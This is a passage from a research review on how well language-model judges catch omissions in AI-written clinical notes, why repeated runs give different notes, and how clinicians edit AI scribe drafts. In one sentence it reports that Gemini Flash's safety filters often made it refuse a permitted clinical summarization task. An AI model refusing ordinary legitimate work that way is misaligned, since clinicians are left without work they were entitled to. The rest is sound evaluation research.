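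| Unsupported statements and missing facts | 0 to 10 | 8 | 0.94 | 0.63 |

The judges did well on added and altered facts, but even the best did only slightly better than guessing on omissions. Judges that looked only for unsupported statements predictably missed omissions. More importantly, asking judges about missing facts helped little.

In practice, a judge is given one note and no clean copy to compare it with. The best design in the table flagged 8.3% of notes that had an omission and 6.5% of clean notes. The yes-or-no judges that checked for missing facts flagged 40% to 42% of notes that had an omission, but also 32% of clean notes.

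Some outside evidence supports both parts of the result. The same design scored 0.83 on MEDEC, a collection of medical texts in which physicians had labeled the errors, even though the design had no source to check the texts against. Fox and colleagues also cite DeLucia and colleagues (2026), who independently found that judges of completeness did little better than chance on a different clinical task.

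### Why an absence is hard to check

A language model judge can detect an invented allergy in a note by looking for that allergy in the transcript. To detect a missing allergy, it has to identify which facts in the transcript belong in the note and then search the note for each one, before it gives a single answer.

Language models may also struggle to detect omissions because they relate each part of their input to other parts, and a deleted sentence isn't there to relate to anything. Fu and colleagues' *AbsenceBench* (2025) gave models an original document and an edited copy. The models were good at finding insertions but scored an average of 56.9% lower on deletions. Marking the gaps with placeholders recovered much of the loss. This wouldn't work for a medical note, because anyone who knew where to put the placeholder would already have found the omission.

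Fox and colleagues also changed the instructions. Their company, Composo, had a judge in production whose prompt included the line "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting the line lowered the share of omissions the judge detected from 16.4% to 13.1%. Telling the judge to report omissions raised the share to 25.6%, but it still flagged 12.1% of clean notes.

Letting the judge reason also helped. On a subset of pairs, one judge's omission score rose from 0.57 to 0.67, but its performance on added and altered facts also improved, so the gap between omissions and these other errors remained.

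### Listing the facts first

The two methods that worked best first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one. The judge therefore had to answer a series of questions such as "Does the note record the clindamycin allergy?" instead of "Is anything missing?"

Giving a judge a checklist wasn't enough by itself. A judge given a new checklist of about 25 items for each consultation scored 0.65 on omissions, barely above the best simple design, and flagged 51% of clean notes. A longer list of about 62 facts raised the score to 0.81, but that judge flagged nearly every clean note because no real note contains all 62.

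One of the better methods was a multi-step pipeline. A model extracted about 39 facts from the transcript without seeing the note. Another step removed weak or duplicate facts and graded the rest by importance. A judge then checked whether the note contained each remaining fact, and the pipeline flagged the note if any critical fact was missing. It detected 24.6% of the notes with an omission and flagged 2.7% of clean notes.

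The number of omissions detected depended heavily on the decision rule. Clean notes contained an average of 95.3% of the listed facts and flawed notes 92.9%. The difference was small because one missing fact among about 38 hardly changes the percentage. On a smaller set of notes, the critical-fact rule detected 2.7 times as many omissions as a cutoff on the percentage of facts present, at the same false-alarm rate.

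The other method put the whole task into one prompt, written by an automatic optimizer, which told the judge to list the facts and check each one. The prompt worked well only when the judge was also allowed to reason. The judge scored each note three times, and the team flagged a note if at least two scores were below 10 out of 10. This flagged 36.9% of notes with an omission and 6.2% of clean notes.

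The single prompt cost about a tenth as much as the pipeline and found more flawed notes. However, the pipeline identified the missing fact, while the single prompt gave only a low score, so a clinician would have to reread the whole transcript to find what was missing.

The pipeline may have done well partly because building the test also involved listing the facts in a transcript, sometimes with the same model. Fox and colleagues answer that the 62-fact judge, which used different prompts and extracted its own facts, ranked pairs about as well. A physician co-author, who didn't know which judge had given which verdict, also reviewed a sample of ten notes on which the pipeline and the best simple judge disagreed, and sided with the pipeline on all ten. Nobody outside the team has reviewed these disagreements, and the labels for the omissions came from language models.

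Results on real notes were quite different. The team ran both methods on 261 notes from its census of AI scribes:

| Method | Test notes with an omission flagged | Clean test notes flagged | Scribe notes with an omission flagged | Scribe notes without a confirmed error flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | 85.1% | 44.2% |

Real notes leave out more facts, so both methods flag more of these notes. Some apparent false alarms may be real omissions that the census panel rejected under its strict instruction. With a new cutoff, the single prompt caught 32.2% of the scribe notes with an omission and flagged 5.2% of those without one.

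Confirmed omissions appeared in 15.4% of the census notes, so 154 of 1,000 similar notes would contain one. The recalibrated prompt would flag about 50 of those and miss the other 104. It would also flag 44 notes that had no confirmed error. A hospital could use the prompt to choose notes for extra review, but unflagged notes would still need a careful reading.

### What both methods still miss

Both methods fail when a note omits a fact from its proper place but mentions it somewhere else. Of the 57 notes like this, the pipeline flagged none and the single prompt flagged four (7%), about the same as the single prompt's false-alarm rate on clean notes.

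In 55 of the 61 pairs of this kind in the full set, the remaining mention of the fact was under a different heading, where a reader who checks only one section would miss it. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately, though they haven't tested this. Some clinicians would say that such a note needs no correction because it still contains the fact.

The pipeline also performs poorly on additions, because its coverage score measures how many facts from the transcript are in the note, and an invented fact doesn't lower it. On added and altered facts it scored 0.66, below all eight simple judges, while the single prompt scored 0.98. A hospital using the pipeline would need a separate check for faithfulness.

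### Variation between judges and between runs

The eight simple judges gave the same note the same verdict across repeated runs 93.2% of the time, but agreement was easy for several of them because they passed nearly all clean notes and nearly all notes with an omission. On a smaller set of notes, the best simple judge's omission score ranged from 0.53 to 0.65 over three runs, while a version of the pipeline without the importance grades stayed between 0.77 and 0.80.

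Language models are especially inconsistent when they judge how important a fact is. When two frontier models graded how serious it would be to omit particular facts, their agreement was close to chance (kappa 0.18). In a second comparison, which included written definitions of each grade, kappa was 0.66, but that comparison also used different models and more facts. A pipeline that flags only critical omissions depends heavily on these grades. The physician co-author reviewed ten facts behind the pipeline's flags and at first considered only one critical, then six after looking at more context, but judged all ten clinically important.

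Switching from GPT to Gemini didn't fix the judges' main weakness, which was detecting omissions. Two of the simple designs, run on a Gemini model, scored above 0.95 on added and altered facts but only 0.55 and 0.68 on omissions. One of them was better than any GPT judge at flagging individual notes, catching about 20% of those with an omission at a false-alarm rate of 1% to 4%.

Judges may also favor notes by models from their own family, perhaps because the style is familiar or because both models overlook the same facts. The designs of several studies don't rule this out. Chung and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B both to write summaries and to judge them, and OpenAI used GPT-5.4 to grade GPT-5.4, though neither result shows that a bias occurred.

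When a language model compares two notes, researchers can easily reduce its bias toward whichever comes first by swapping their order, a technique listed in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*. Swapping doesn't address a bias toward a familiar style. To look for that, researchers could have GPT and Claude judges both grade notes by GPT and Claude. If each judge graded its own family's notes higher, favoritism would be a likely explanation. If both graded the same notes higher, those notes might be better, or the judges might share a bias. Researchers would need clinicians to grade a sample to find out which.

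## Repeated runs: does the same request give the same note?

All of these methods judge notes that a chatbot has already written. The chatbot might write a different note if it received the same request again, so a good result for one note may not hold for the next. Researchers test this by sending the same request several times and comparing the results.

### Repeatability and reproducibility

Shyr, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility*, took their definitions of repeatability and reproducibility from draft guidance by the US Food and Drug Administration. They tested repeatability by keeping the case, model, prompt and settings the same, and reproducibility by changing the prompt, though a hospital might instead change the model version.

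They measured both properties with a semantic score and an internal score. For the semantic score, software turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then averages the similarity over all pairs of runs. The internal score is based on the probability the model gives each possible next word. It is high when nearly all the probability falls on one or two words, and low when it is spread over many. This score can reveal that a diagnosis was chosen almost at random, but it also counts harmless uncertainty, such as whether to write "begin" or "start".

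The team ran three models on 518 medical exam questions and 90 rare-disease cases, using five prompts and 100 runs per combination, for a total of 912,000 answers. For ChatGPT-4's exam answers, they also checked whether repeatable answers were more often right. Correct and incorrect answers were about equally repeatable with four of the five prompts, but correct answers had higher internal repeatability scores with the fifth. Reproducibility had no significant link with accuracy. The study's definitions apply to notes, but its results may not, because the task was diagnosis.

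### Why the same request gives different notes

**Sampling.** A language model writes one word, or piece of a word, at a time. After "The patient", it might give "reports" a probability of 60%, "describes" 30% and "notes" 10%. The software then picks one at random according to those probabilities.

The temperature setting, *T*, changes these probabilities. The software raises each one to the power of 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 100%. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged. At 0.5, each probability is squared, so 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, or 78%, 20% and 2% after rescaling. As the temperature approaches 0, the probability of the most likely word, "reports", approaches 100%, and at 0 the software always picks it. Each word also affects the probabilities of the words after it, so one early difference can change what the note covers later.

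In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) ran everyday prompts, such as requests for gardening advice, repeatedly at different temperatures. At a temperature of 0.7, almost every run of GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B produced a new text. At 0, the number of different texts fell to 24% of the number of runs for GPT-4o-mini and 9% for Llama. When Nicholson also reworded the prompts slightly, the figures at 0 rose to 57% and 27%. Nicholson compared only the wording, so the results don't show how often the meaning changed.

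**Server load.** A model that always chooses the most likely next word should produce the same text every time, but GPT-4o-mini's output still varied. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a technical article from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces most of this kind of variation to rounding differences that change with server load.

Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

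A server processes requests from many users together in a batch. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, and the software groups its additions differently for different batch sizes, which slightly changes the rounding. This usually makes no difference, but it can change which of two almost equally likely words is ranked first.

Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at a temperature of 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 word pieces. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and further differences followed. When the company changed the software so that batch size no longer affected the order of additions, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, an improved version of the modified software took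 42 seconds for work that normally took 26.

Results can also vary between runs on medical tasks. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026) describes tests in which models searched clinical notes for details that could identify patients. The results varied over five runs, even with identical prompts and a temperature of 0.

**Model updates.** A company can change a model or the computers that run it without changing the name users see. Tests run in March and June may therefore measure different systems. Fox and colleagues couldn't get a version identifier for any of the three AI scribes in their census, so they could record only the months when they collected the notes, June and August 2026.

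When someone repeats a request in the same chat, the first answer becomes part of the input. That was the main flaw in the repeat test by Kernberg and colleagues.

### What users can control

Chat apps hide most of these conditions. Ma, Xue and colleagues (2026) used ChatGPT-5.5 through its website in May 2026 for *Evaluation of a large language model for clinician-facing preoperative cost-communication preparation*, and they couldn't see or set the exact model version or the temperature.

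Developers who connect to a model directly have had more control, but many current models no longer let them set the temperature. In October 2026, Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment*, tested seven models, each through two commercial services. Two OpenAI models and two Claude models rejected a temperature of 0 on both services. The two Google models accepted the setting but, according to Google's documentation, ignored it. Only Claude Haiku 4.5, an older model, ran at 0.

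The task was to check whether public documents about blood glucose meters met a requirement. Each model had to answer "Satisfied", "Not satisfied" or "Cannot determine", explain why and quote its evidence. Suzuki sent 70 prompts to each deployment five times a day for two days. This table shows the number of prompts, out of 70, on which the five answers from the first day were not all the same:

| Model and service | Verdict | Passages cited | Any of the text |
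|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini API | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Amazon Bedrock | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude API | 4 | 11 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI API | 6 | 11 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude API | 11 | 23 | 70 |
| GPT-6 Luna, Azure OpenAI | 18 | 25 | 70 |

One requirement was at least two meters and at least ten measurements per glucose level. In five runs on one device, Claude Opus 5.5 answered "Satisfied" once, "Not satisfied" once and "Cannot determine" three times.

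Over the two days, 12 of the 14 deployments changed at least one verdict. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdicts all day but changed one or two overnight, depending on the service, so a one-day test would have missed the change. The model's name stayed the same, and Suzuki, who had no access to the providers' systems, couldn't tell whether they had changed the model, the hardware or something else.

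Suzuki also ran an open model, Gemma 4 31B, on his own server and sent it eight requests at a time. With a software feature that removes the effect of batch size turned on, every answer was identical from run to run. With it off, the text varied on 58 of the 70 prompts and the verdict varied on five. This supports Thinking Machines' explanation. In this test, the feature added only 18% to the running time.

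Suzuki works for a company that built the fully repeatable system described in the paper, so he has a commercial reason to stress the problem. The paper also tested a task other than note-writing, which may produce more variation because many verdicts were close calls. But the results show that users can no longer set the temperature to 0, the usual remedy in older studies, with several leading models.

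### Twelve models, ten notes per visit

Carandang and colleagues ran a much larger repeat test than Kernberg and colleagues. They asked 12 models from Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI to write ten notes on each of the 112 plain conversations in ACI-Bench, for a total of 13,440 notes. They set the temperature to 0 and adjusted two related settings, where available, to reduce randomness further. They listed 17 possible headings in the prompt and instructed the models to use only the relevant ones.

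The team's strictest measure, the consistency rate, is the share of all possible pairs of notes in which the two texts are identical, character for character:

consistency rate = identical pairs ÷ [*k*(*k* − 1) / 2] × 100

Here *k* is the number of notes. Ten notes make 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs. If nine of the notes are identical, 9 × 8 / 2 = 36 pairs match, so the rate is 36/45, or 80%. If eight are identical and the other two differ from them and from each other, the rate is 28/45, or 62%. The rate falls faster than the number of matching notes.

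The team measured similarity of meaning with BERTScore, which matches words by how they are used. They compared the ten notes with each other and then with the reference note. The figures below are medians over the 112 visits.

| Model | Identical pairs | Similarity between runs | Similarity to reference note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0% | 96.9% | 86.5% |
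| Llama 3.2 1B | 100% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100% | 100% | 83.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.6% | 98.4% | 83.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80.0% | 100% | 85.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 22.2% | 96.3% | 86.7% |
| Mistral Small | 62.2% | 100% | 85.7% |
| Mistral Large | 8.9% | 97.8% | 84.4% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4.4% | 96.1% | 85.6% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 97.5% | 87.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 97.4% | 87.3% |

For GPT-4o, a median of 0% means that in at least half of the visits, no two of the ten notes were identical. Carandang and colleagues concluded that the meaning of the notes stayed stable for all 12 models, even when the wording changed. They rated Llama 3.1 70B the most reliable overall and recommended that hospitals run it or Mistral Small on their own computers, which would also keep patient data in-house.

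Those two models could have received perfect similarity scores even if some of their notes differed substantially. The team's description of its method indicates that each visit's score was the median over its 45 pairs of notes, which is 100% whenever more than half of the pairs are identical. If eight of the ten notes are identical, they make up 28 of the 45 pairs, so the other two notes could both omit a penicillin allergy without lowering the score.

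The comparison between companies is also uneven because the team ran OpenAI's models through OpenAI's own service and all the others through Amazon Bedrock. Suzuki later found that Claude Haiku 4.5 varied far less through Bedrock than through Anthropic's service, so part of OpenAI's low consistency could come from the service. But the service can't explain every low score, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet also scored 0% through Bedrock. The team didn't run any of the models on a hospital's own computers, so it is unclear whether Llama 3.1 70B would be as consistent there.

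### Why 97.5% and 53% can both be right

GPT-4o's notes were 97.5% similar from run to run. In the earlier study by Kernberg and colleagues, only 53% of facts were correct in all three of ChatGPT-4's notes on a visit. The gap is probably wider because the two studies used different models and visits, Kernberg's one-line prompt did not specify what the note should contain, and ChatGPT ran with its normal randomness.

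The 53% also mixes accuracy with repeatability, because it leaves out facts that ChatGPT-4 missed every time. About 17% of facts were correct in none of the notes, so about 70% in total were either correct in every run or not correct in any.

But the main reason is that the two studies measured different things. Consider two versions of a line from a note:

> No chest pain. Doxycycline 100 mg twice a day.

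> Chest pain. Doxycycline 200 mg twice a day.

The two lines differ by only two words, but the second adds a symptom and doubles the dose. Changes this small would barely lower the BERTScore between two otherwise identical full-length notes, while harmlessly rewording several sentences could lower it more. A similarity of 97.5% could therefore mean that GPT-4o only varied its phrasing or that it changed several facts.

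BERTScore's narrow range also makes high values easy to reach. In *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering*, Buskila (2026) had five models answer each patient question ten times at a temperature of 0.2. Depending on the model, 76% to 99% of the answers were unique, but the average similarity between runs was 0.94 to 0.97. Buskila concluded that the variation was overwhelmingly in the phrasing.

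In the same paper, a language-model judge gave the five models average scores for correctness and safety from 0.45 to 0.73 on one of the two sets of questions, but their BERTScores against the reference answers all fell between 0.843 and 0.848. If BERTScore barely reflects a quality gap that large, it could also miss changes in meaning between runs. Buskila acknowledges that even the lowest BERTScores are high and advises using BERTScore together with other measures.

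### Facts that come and go

Researchers can avoid this problem by checking each fact in every run. No published study appears to have done so for complete medical notes written by models released in 2026, though a few come close.

Laxman (2026), in *Stochastic Incompleteness*, had eight models discuss a heart attack case and then summarize it, 50 times each. He scored the summaries on 16 important facts. Llama 4 Scout mentioned the blocked artery that had caused the heart attack in only 22% of its summaries, although it identified the blockage correctly when asked directly. None of the 100 summaries by the two Llama models contained a hallucination, so checking each statement against the source would have found nothing wrong with them.

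Four other models included 83% to 92% of the facts, with little variation between runs. But Laxman used only one case, and most of the models date from 2025 or earlier. Each summary also came at the end of a 30-step conversation, so differences in the models' earlier replies may have carried over into the summaries.

Ma and colleagues tested a newer model, ChatGPT-5.5, on a different task. The model read the records of patients awaiting a knee replacement and listed the cost issues the doctor should raise with each patient, such as the extra tests a diabetic patient might need. Before the test, a panel of experts had agreed on the issues for each case. For 24 patients, the team made the request three times, each in a new chat.

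| Runs that included the issue | Number of issues | Share | Expected if omissions fell at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 126 | 70% | 58% |
| Two | 27 | 15% | 35% |
| One | 18 | 10% | 7% |
| None | 9 | 5% | 0.5% |

The last column is calculated as if every issue had the average 83.3% chance of inclusion in each run. As with ChatGPT-4's notes, some issues were much easier to miss than others. A typical run missed 30 issues, nine of which were missing from all three runs.

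The three runs covered 149, 151 and 150 of the 180 issues, so anyone who compared only these totals would have missed almost all of the variation and thought the model was very consistent.

In a separate task, the model only had to decide whether each of 17 conditions, such as high blood pressure, applied to each patient. There, 94% of its answers were the same in all three runs, compared with 75% of the issues on the checklists. Closed questions seem to leave less room for variation than open-ended writing. A medical note falls between the two, because most of its facts are in the source but the model still has to decide which ones to include.

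Doses can also vary between runs. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) had small language models act as agents that order tests and medication in a simulated record system. With five runs per task at a temperature of 0.7, Llama 3.1 8B placed at least one order in 43 tasks. In 28 of these, the code, the dose or the substance to be tested differed between runs. In 22 of the 43, the benchmark recorded the same failing grade for every run, although the model had done different things. At a temperature of 0.05, the clinical content didn't differ in any of the 21 tasks with orders. The team had compressed these small models to run on local hardware, so the rates don't apply to leading chatbots.

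### A note can be repeatable and wrong

Identical notes aren't necessarily good ones. In Carandang's results, Llama 3.2 1B produced the same note every time, but its notes were the least similar to the reference notes. The most similar notes came from GPT-4o-mini, which almost never repeated itself exactly. Similarity to a reference is only rough evidence of quality. In a more extreme case, Laxman found that Gemini Flash's responses were very consistent but included only 16% of the facts, because its safety filters often made it refuse the request.

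Setting the temperature to 0 can make an error that appears in some notes appear in all of them. Suppose a patient has crackles in the right lung, but the doctor mumbles the side, and the model gives "left" a probability of 55% and "right" 45%. At a temperature of 1, 55% of notes would name the wrong lung. At 0, every note would, and a repeat test would show perfect agreement.

Laxman describes accuracy and predictability as independent, based on a correlation of −0.24 across eight models. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.8 and 0.6, so a strong link is still possible.

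Repeatability still helps developers. If a system always returns the same note for the same request, any difference after a prompt change must come from that change. Consistent errors are also easier to find in testing. If a chatbot omits allergies in only one note out of ten, a short test could easily miss the problem, and clinicians would have to check every note.

### How to run a repeat test

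The weaknesses of these studies suggest a basic protocol:

1. Start a new chat for every run, and paste in exactly the same prompt and source.
2. Record the model version, the service, the settings and the date. Where the version is hidden, say so. Run the test on at least two days.
3. Generate several notes for each case, and decide on the number in advance.
4. Mark every fact on a checklist as correct, wrong or missing in each note, and list the additions separately.
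5. Report the variation between runs of the same case separately from the variation between cases.

A few identical runs prove little about a single case. Suzuki points out that after five identical results, the chance that any given run produces a different result could still be as high as 45%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After ten, it could be as high as 26%, and it takes 59 to rule out a chance above 5%. Few teams could check 59 notes per case by hand. Testing more cases with three to five runs each would give a better estimate of how much a model varies on average, but it would still miss rare changes in any one case.

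The number of runs also affects the result when researchers count facts that changed at least once. Suppose a chatbot includes a fact 90% of the time, at random. The chance that the fact appears in some notes but not others is 27% in three runs and 65% in ten. Bellibatlu and colleagues avoid this problem by also reporting pairwise disagreement, the share of pairs of runs that differ. Here it is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%, for any number of runs, so studies with different numbers of runs can be compared.

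The reason for separating the two kinds of variation is easiest to see with invented figures for the share of facts that two models record correctly:

| | Visit 1, three runs | Visit 2, three runs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90%, 90%, 90% | 70%, 70%, 70% | 80% |
| Model B | 90%, 80%, 70% | 70%, 80%, 90% | 80% |

A single average and range for all six notes would make the two models look alike, because both average 80% with scores from 70% to 90%. Model A does worse on the second visit, perhaps because that visit is longer or more complex, and running the model again wouldn't help. Model B does equally well on both visits, but its scores vary between runs. Even Model A's steady scores could hide a change in which facts it omits, as the three runs by Ma and colleagues show, so the checklist results need to be compared fact by fact.

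To measure reproducibility, researchers also have to change a condition and separate its effect from the ordinary variation between runs. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026) tests health chatbots through different means of access, and its method would work for notes. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a new prompt changes its notes. It could generate three notes for the same visit with the old prompt and three with the new one, then calculate the overlap in facts for every pair, meaning the facts in both notes as a share of the facts in either. There are three pairs within each prompt and nine that mix the two. If the overlap is clearly lower in the mixed pairs over many visits, the new prompt has changed the content. If it is about the same, the differences between the prompts are no bigger than those between two runs of one prompt.

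### Does merging several drafts help?

If each draft omits different facts, a clinician could generate several and combine them. In a single ChatGPT-4 note, an estimated 63–73% of facts were correct. Combining its three drafts would have raised this to about 83% at best.

The merged note could also have contained seven or more additions, if none of them overlapped between drafts. Drafts can contradict each other. If one draft has the crackles in the left lung and another has them in the right, the clinician has to go back to the transcript or the patient. Reading and reconciling three notes may take longer than correcting one.

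One alternative is to keep only what appears in at least two of three drafts. This would remove most one-off additions, but it would also lose some issues the experts identified. In Ma and colleagues' results, this rule would have covered 85% of those issues, compared with 95% for all three runs combined and about 83% for a single run.

Combining everything from the three runs would also have reduced safety. The team looked for content that could mislead a patient or doctor, such as an unfounded assurance that costs wouldn't rise. Each run contained such content in three or four of the 24 cases. Going by the published agreement figures, it appeared in five cases across the three runs, and a merged checklist would have included all of it unless the doctor caught it.

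Three drafts may not be enough to catch a fact that a model rarely includes. If the blocked artery appears in 22% of Llama 4 Scout's summaries, the chance that at least one of three includes it is 1 − 0.78³, or about 53%. Reaching 95% would take 13 drafts. Asking directly about the artery would be much quicker, and Laxman found that the model could answer that question correctly.

Differences between drafts may be more useful as a guide to what needs checking. If an allergy appears in one draft but not the other two, the clinician knows to check the source for it. Suzuki notes that other researchers already use disagreement between runs as a sign of uncertainty. Comparing drafts wouldn't reveal a fact that every draft omits or an error that every draft repeats, so the clinician would still have to compare the final note with what happened in the visit.

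## Drafts in clinical use: editing, missed errors and reported harm

Most of the tests described so far assess only the model's draft. In a clinic, someone who was at the visit reads the draft, edits it and signs it, often with other patients waiting. This removes some errors, but others enter the record and may affect the patient's care. The rate of wrong doses in drafts, for example, doesn't show how often they remain in signed notes or how often patients take them.

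Nearly all the evidence from clinics concerns AI scribes, and the surveys of use don't count general-purpose chatbots separately. For example, more than 40% of Australian doctors use AI scribes, according to a Digital Rights Watch report cited in the University of Melbourne's *Clinicians are using AI scribes, but what happens to your medical data?*

Findings about how clinicians read and edit AI scribe drafts probably apply to chatbot drafts too, since clinicians have to check fluent text in both cases. Error rates are less transferable. A scribe can transcribe the patient's words incorrectly, while a clinician who pastes a transcript into a chatbot has the text to check the note against. A scribe's vendor can log every edit, but when a clinician copies a note from a chat window into the record, the hospital usually has no draft to compare it with.

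### Physicians' ratings of their own drafts

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) describes a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in July and August 2024. Thirty-one physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts in a survey, typically about four hours after the visit. The survey took a median of 38 seconds to complete.

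The survey covered four types of error: omissions, hallucinations, bias and "accidental inclusions". An accidental inclusion was real information from the visit that the scribe got wrong or attributed to the wrong person, such as a spouse's anxiety medication listed as the patient's. Physicians rated the severity of each error from 0 (negligible risk) to 5 (serious and imminent risk), assuming that nobody corrected it.

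| Severity | Inclusions | Omissions | Hallucinations | Bias | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | Wrong instruction to continue the current metformin dose |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 2 | Patient wrongly described as having diabetes |
| 3 | 9 | 12 | 14 | 1 | Patient wrongly described as taking methadone |
| 2 | 7 | 17 | 10 | 0 | Electrocardiogram results reported as an echocardiogram |
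| 1 | 12 | 28 | 8 | 1 | Spine clinic appointment missing |
| Total | 33 | 64 | 41 | 4 | |

Omissions were the most common error, appearing in 18% of drafts, compared with 11.5% for hallucinations. But physicians rated 22% of the hallucinations 4 or 5, compared with 11% of the omissions. Asgari and colleagues found a similar pattern in their sentence-by-sentence audit.

Nineteen drafts (5.3%) had at least one error rated 4 or 5, which Taylor describes as posing serious or imminent risk. With only 356 drafts rated, the true share could be from about 3% to 8%. If the rated drafts were typical, about 400 of the 7,545 drafts would have contained such an error.

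Taylor calls the other 94.7% of drafts free from significant errors. That group includes drafts whose worst error was rated 3, such as the false statement about methadone. Physicians had no concerns about 68% of the drafts.

Even the 68% may be slightly too high, because the results combine errors rated 0 with drafts that had no errors. One of the paper's examples of an error rated 0 is advice on substance abuse that the physician never gave.

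All of these figures describe drafts. The severity ratings are the physicians' predictions of harm, and the pilot didn't follow patients to see whether any occurred.

### What the signing physician can miss

The physician who saw the patient is in some ways the best judge of a draft, because an outside reviewer with a transcript can't know what the physician saw during a silent examination or which of the patient's complaints mattered most.

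However, the Davis physicians rated the drafts from memory, without checking a recording. The survey defined an omission as something the physician would have included in a note written without AI, so a physician who had forgotten that the patient mentioned weight loss wouldn't report it as missing. This may partly explain why the physicians found omissions in fewer than one in five drafts, while Kernberg and colleagues, working from checklists, found about 20 omissions in a typical ChatGPT-4 note. The scribe was probably also better than ChatGPT-4, so it is unknown how much of the difference comes from rating from memory.

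The physicians had volunteered for the pilot, and Taylor acknowledges that this could have biased the results. The team asked each physician to rate 20 drafts, but the median number rated was 11. Those who found the scribe frustrating may have been more or less likely to complete the survey. Only one physician rated each draft, so the pilot can't show whether a second would have given the same severity score.

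Fox and colleagues cite a 2026 study in five countries in which clinicians who weren't at the visits found errors in 6.2% of AI-generated notes, while an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes. The clinicians may have missed errors, or the software may have flagged acceptable text. Everyone who wrote the study was affiliated with the vendor under evaluation.

Other studies in clinics also rely on self-reports. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, clinicians audited a random selection of their own notes and found that hallucinations and omissions were infrequent. Reviewers can compare a note with a recording without access to the model, and several teams have done so, although this paper argues that independent validation is difficult because vendors keep their models private.

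*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), a randomized trial by Lukac and colleagues, tested Microsoft's DAX Copilot and Nabla with 238 physicians, including a control group without a scribe. Users of both products reported clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally", with average scores of 2.7 and 2.8 on a five-point scale. These answers are imprecise, because a physician who noticed an error in one note out of 20 and another who noticed one in 200 might both choose "occasionally". They also leave out any errors the physicians missed.

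### What edit rates measure

Vendors do not need a survey to measure how much clinicians edit drafts. In the Davis pilot, the vendor counted every word a physician added, deleted or replaced, and divided the total by the number of words in the final note. Technical problems limited the note-level data to 960 notes. The median change was 9.0%, and physicians left 14.9% of the notes unedited. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

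This measure weights every word equally. Suppose a 300-word draft puts the crackles in the wrong lung and omits a penicillin allergy. The physician changes "left" to "right" and adds "Penicillin allergy (rash)". Those four edits in a 303-word note give an edit rate of 1.3%, lower than the average for the physician who edited least. Another physician who cuts 100 words of accurate but repetitive text from the same draft, and misses both errors, has an edit rate of 50% (100/200).

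The results by specialty also suggest that edit rates and error rates measure different things:

| Specialty | Drafts rated | Median quality score (0 to 4) | Notes with edit data | Median share of words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family practice | 182 | 4.0 | 571 | 8.3% |
| Internal medicine | 115 | 4.0 | 364 | 9.5% |
| Otolaryngology | 26 | 4.0 | 21 | 34.4% |
| Pediatrics | 18 | 3.8 | 4 | 22.4% |

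The otolaryngologists (ear, nose and throat specialists) gave a perfect score to all 26 drafts they rated, yet changed about a third of the words in a typical note. There were only three of them, and the drafts they rated may not be the notes with edit data, but they were probably changing style, length or layout more than correcting errors. The same may be true of the whole pilot, since physicians had no concerns about 68% of the rated drafts but edited 85% of the notes with edit data.

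Interviews and surveys had similar findings. In *Physician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes*, physicians mostly criticized the drafts' accuracy and style, particularly their length and the editing they required, though some thought the extra length captured details that would otherwise have been missed. Clinicians in *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology* reported that proofreading and editing sometimes offset the time the scribe had saved. This gives clinicians who use a scribe to save time a reason to proofread quickly.

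A physician may leave a draft unedited because it is good or because they barely read it. If the 143 unedited notes in the pilot had serious errors as often as the rated drafts, about eight entered the record with a serious error. If the physicians read carefully and left only good drafts unedited, the number could be zero. Taylor does not report how many drafts with serious errors went unedited.

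Taylor recommends monitoring both heavily edited and unedited notes over time. A rise in unedited notes could mean that the software has improved or that physicians have become less careful. A hospital could find out which by having another clinician check a sample of unedited notes against the recordings.

### How many planted errors do reviewers catch?

In a 2025 experiment, separate from their audit of two scribes, Biro and colleagues planted errors in drafts, so they knew exactly what the reviewing physicians should find. According to Fox and colleagues, the physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the planted omissions and about the same share of the planted objective errors.

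Unlike language-model judges, these physicians were about as good at finding omissions as other errors. Human review may therefore catch some omissions that an automated check misses, though at these rates it would still miss most of them.

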